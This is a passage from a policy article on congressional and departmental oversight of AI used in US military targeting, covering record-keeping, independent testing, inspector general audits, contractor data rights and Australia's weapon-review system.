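The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, but its scope is explicitly wider. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would extend the department's rules to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including target development. That should cover Maven. A final law that combined the House's scope with the Senate's record-keeping requirements would help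 investigators more than either version alone.

Negotiators were still working on the final bill in November 2026. Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If the final bill omits the record-keeping rules, he will be well placed to propose them again.

One part of the Senate bill could weaken independent testing. It would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority for operational tests, the National Law Review reports. The command would then help judge whether weapons it wants in use quickly are ready. The bill also gives the Pentagon's operational test office a role in checking autonomous weapons, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

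### Inspectors general, secrecy and contractors' rights

Congress mostly relies on what the Pentagon reports, but the department's inspector general can open an investigation and examine classified records. Even without an attack to investigate, inspectors could pick 20 recent updates at random, ask for the regression tests and replay a few cases. This would be a much stronger check than GAO's October survey of ten projects. However, the law lets the defence secretary stop an investigation to protect national security, though Congress must then receive the reasons.

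Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn. Armed forces have good reason to classify detailed test results, but less reason to hide whether a test took place, who approved the release or how many near misses occurred. The new software instruction encourages the department to share its code, but exempts code written mainly for national security systems from the law behind that policy. Outside researchers are therefore unlikely to find a targeting model in a public repository.

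Contractors can also hold evidence that investigators need. If a supplier keeps the model on its own servers and deletes the old version after an update, nobody can replay the attack using both versions. The June memorandum's ban on disabling deployed models does not by itself require a supplier to hand over a retired one.

The September instruction calls for enough rights over software to operate, maintain, modify and secure it. That list does not include investigating an attack, although a right to modify software may require much of the same access. The instruction also tells departments to prefer commercial products to new software of their own, which makes suppliers' terms more important. For software that a supplier runs as a service, it recommends that contracts cover the return and destruction of data when the contract ends. Destroying the data could erase the only record of what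 an operator saw, unless somebody first checks for open investigations.

Congress is debating a similar problem with ordinary equipment. Both chambers' bills contain "right to repair" provisions, which would make it easier for the services to fix what they have bought. But Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee doubted that major reforms would survive. For targeting software, the Pentagon could act without a new law by refusing to buy a model unless the supplier deposits a working copy of every released version with the government.

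### Australia's approach

Australia puts more emphasis on control throughout a weapon's life. According to Boulanin and colleagues, it has described to other states a system that runs from design to use. Such systems typically involve engineers, weapons specialists, legal advisers and a commander, all acting for the state. Australia's system, together with its guide extending legal reviews into a weapon's time in service, gives lawyers a reason to ask for records of each update. Under the American rules, lawyers review a weapon again only after certain changes.

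Dividing the work among so many people makes it easier to show that the state failed, because all of them are its agents, but it may make it harder to convict any one of them. The United States has joined neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute. Australia has joined both, so the International Criminal Court could try an Australian official over a war crime if Australia was unwilling or genuinely unable to investigate.

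However, Australia's controls operate inside the government and do not by themselves inform parliament. The American duty to notify Congress of waivers is narrow, but it exposes a specific decision to people who did not make it. A country could combine both approaches by having lawyers follow each update and giving legislators a yearly count of updates, failed regression tests and near misses.
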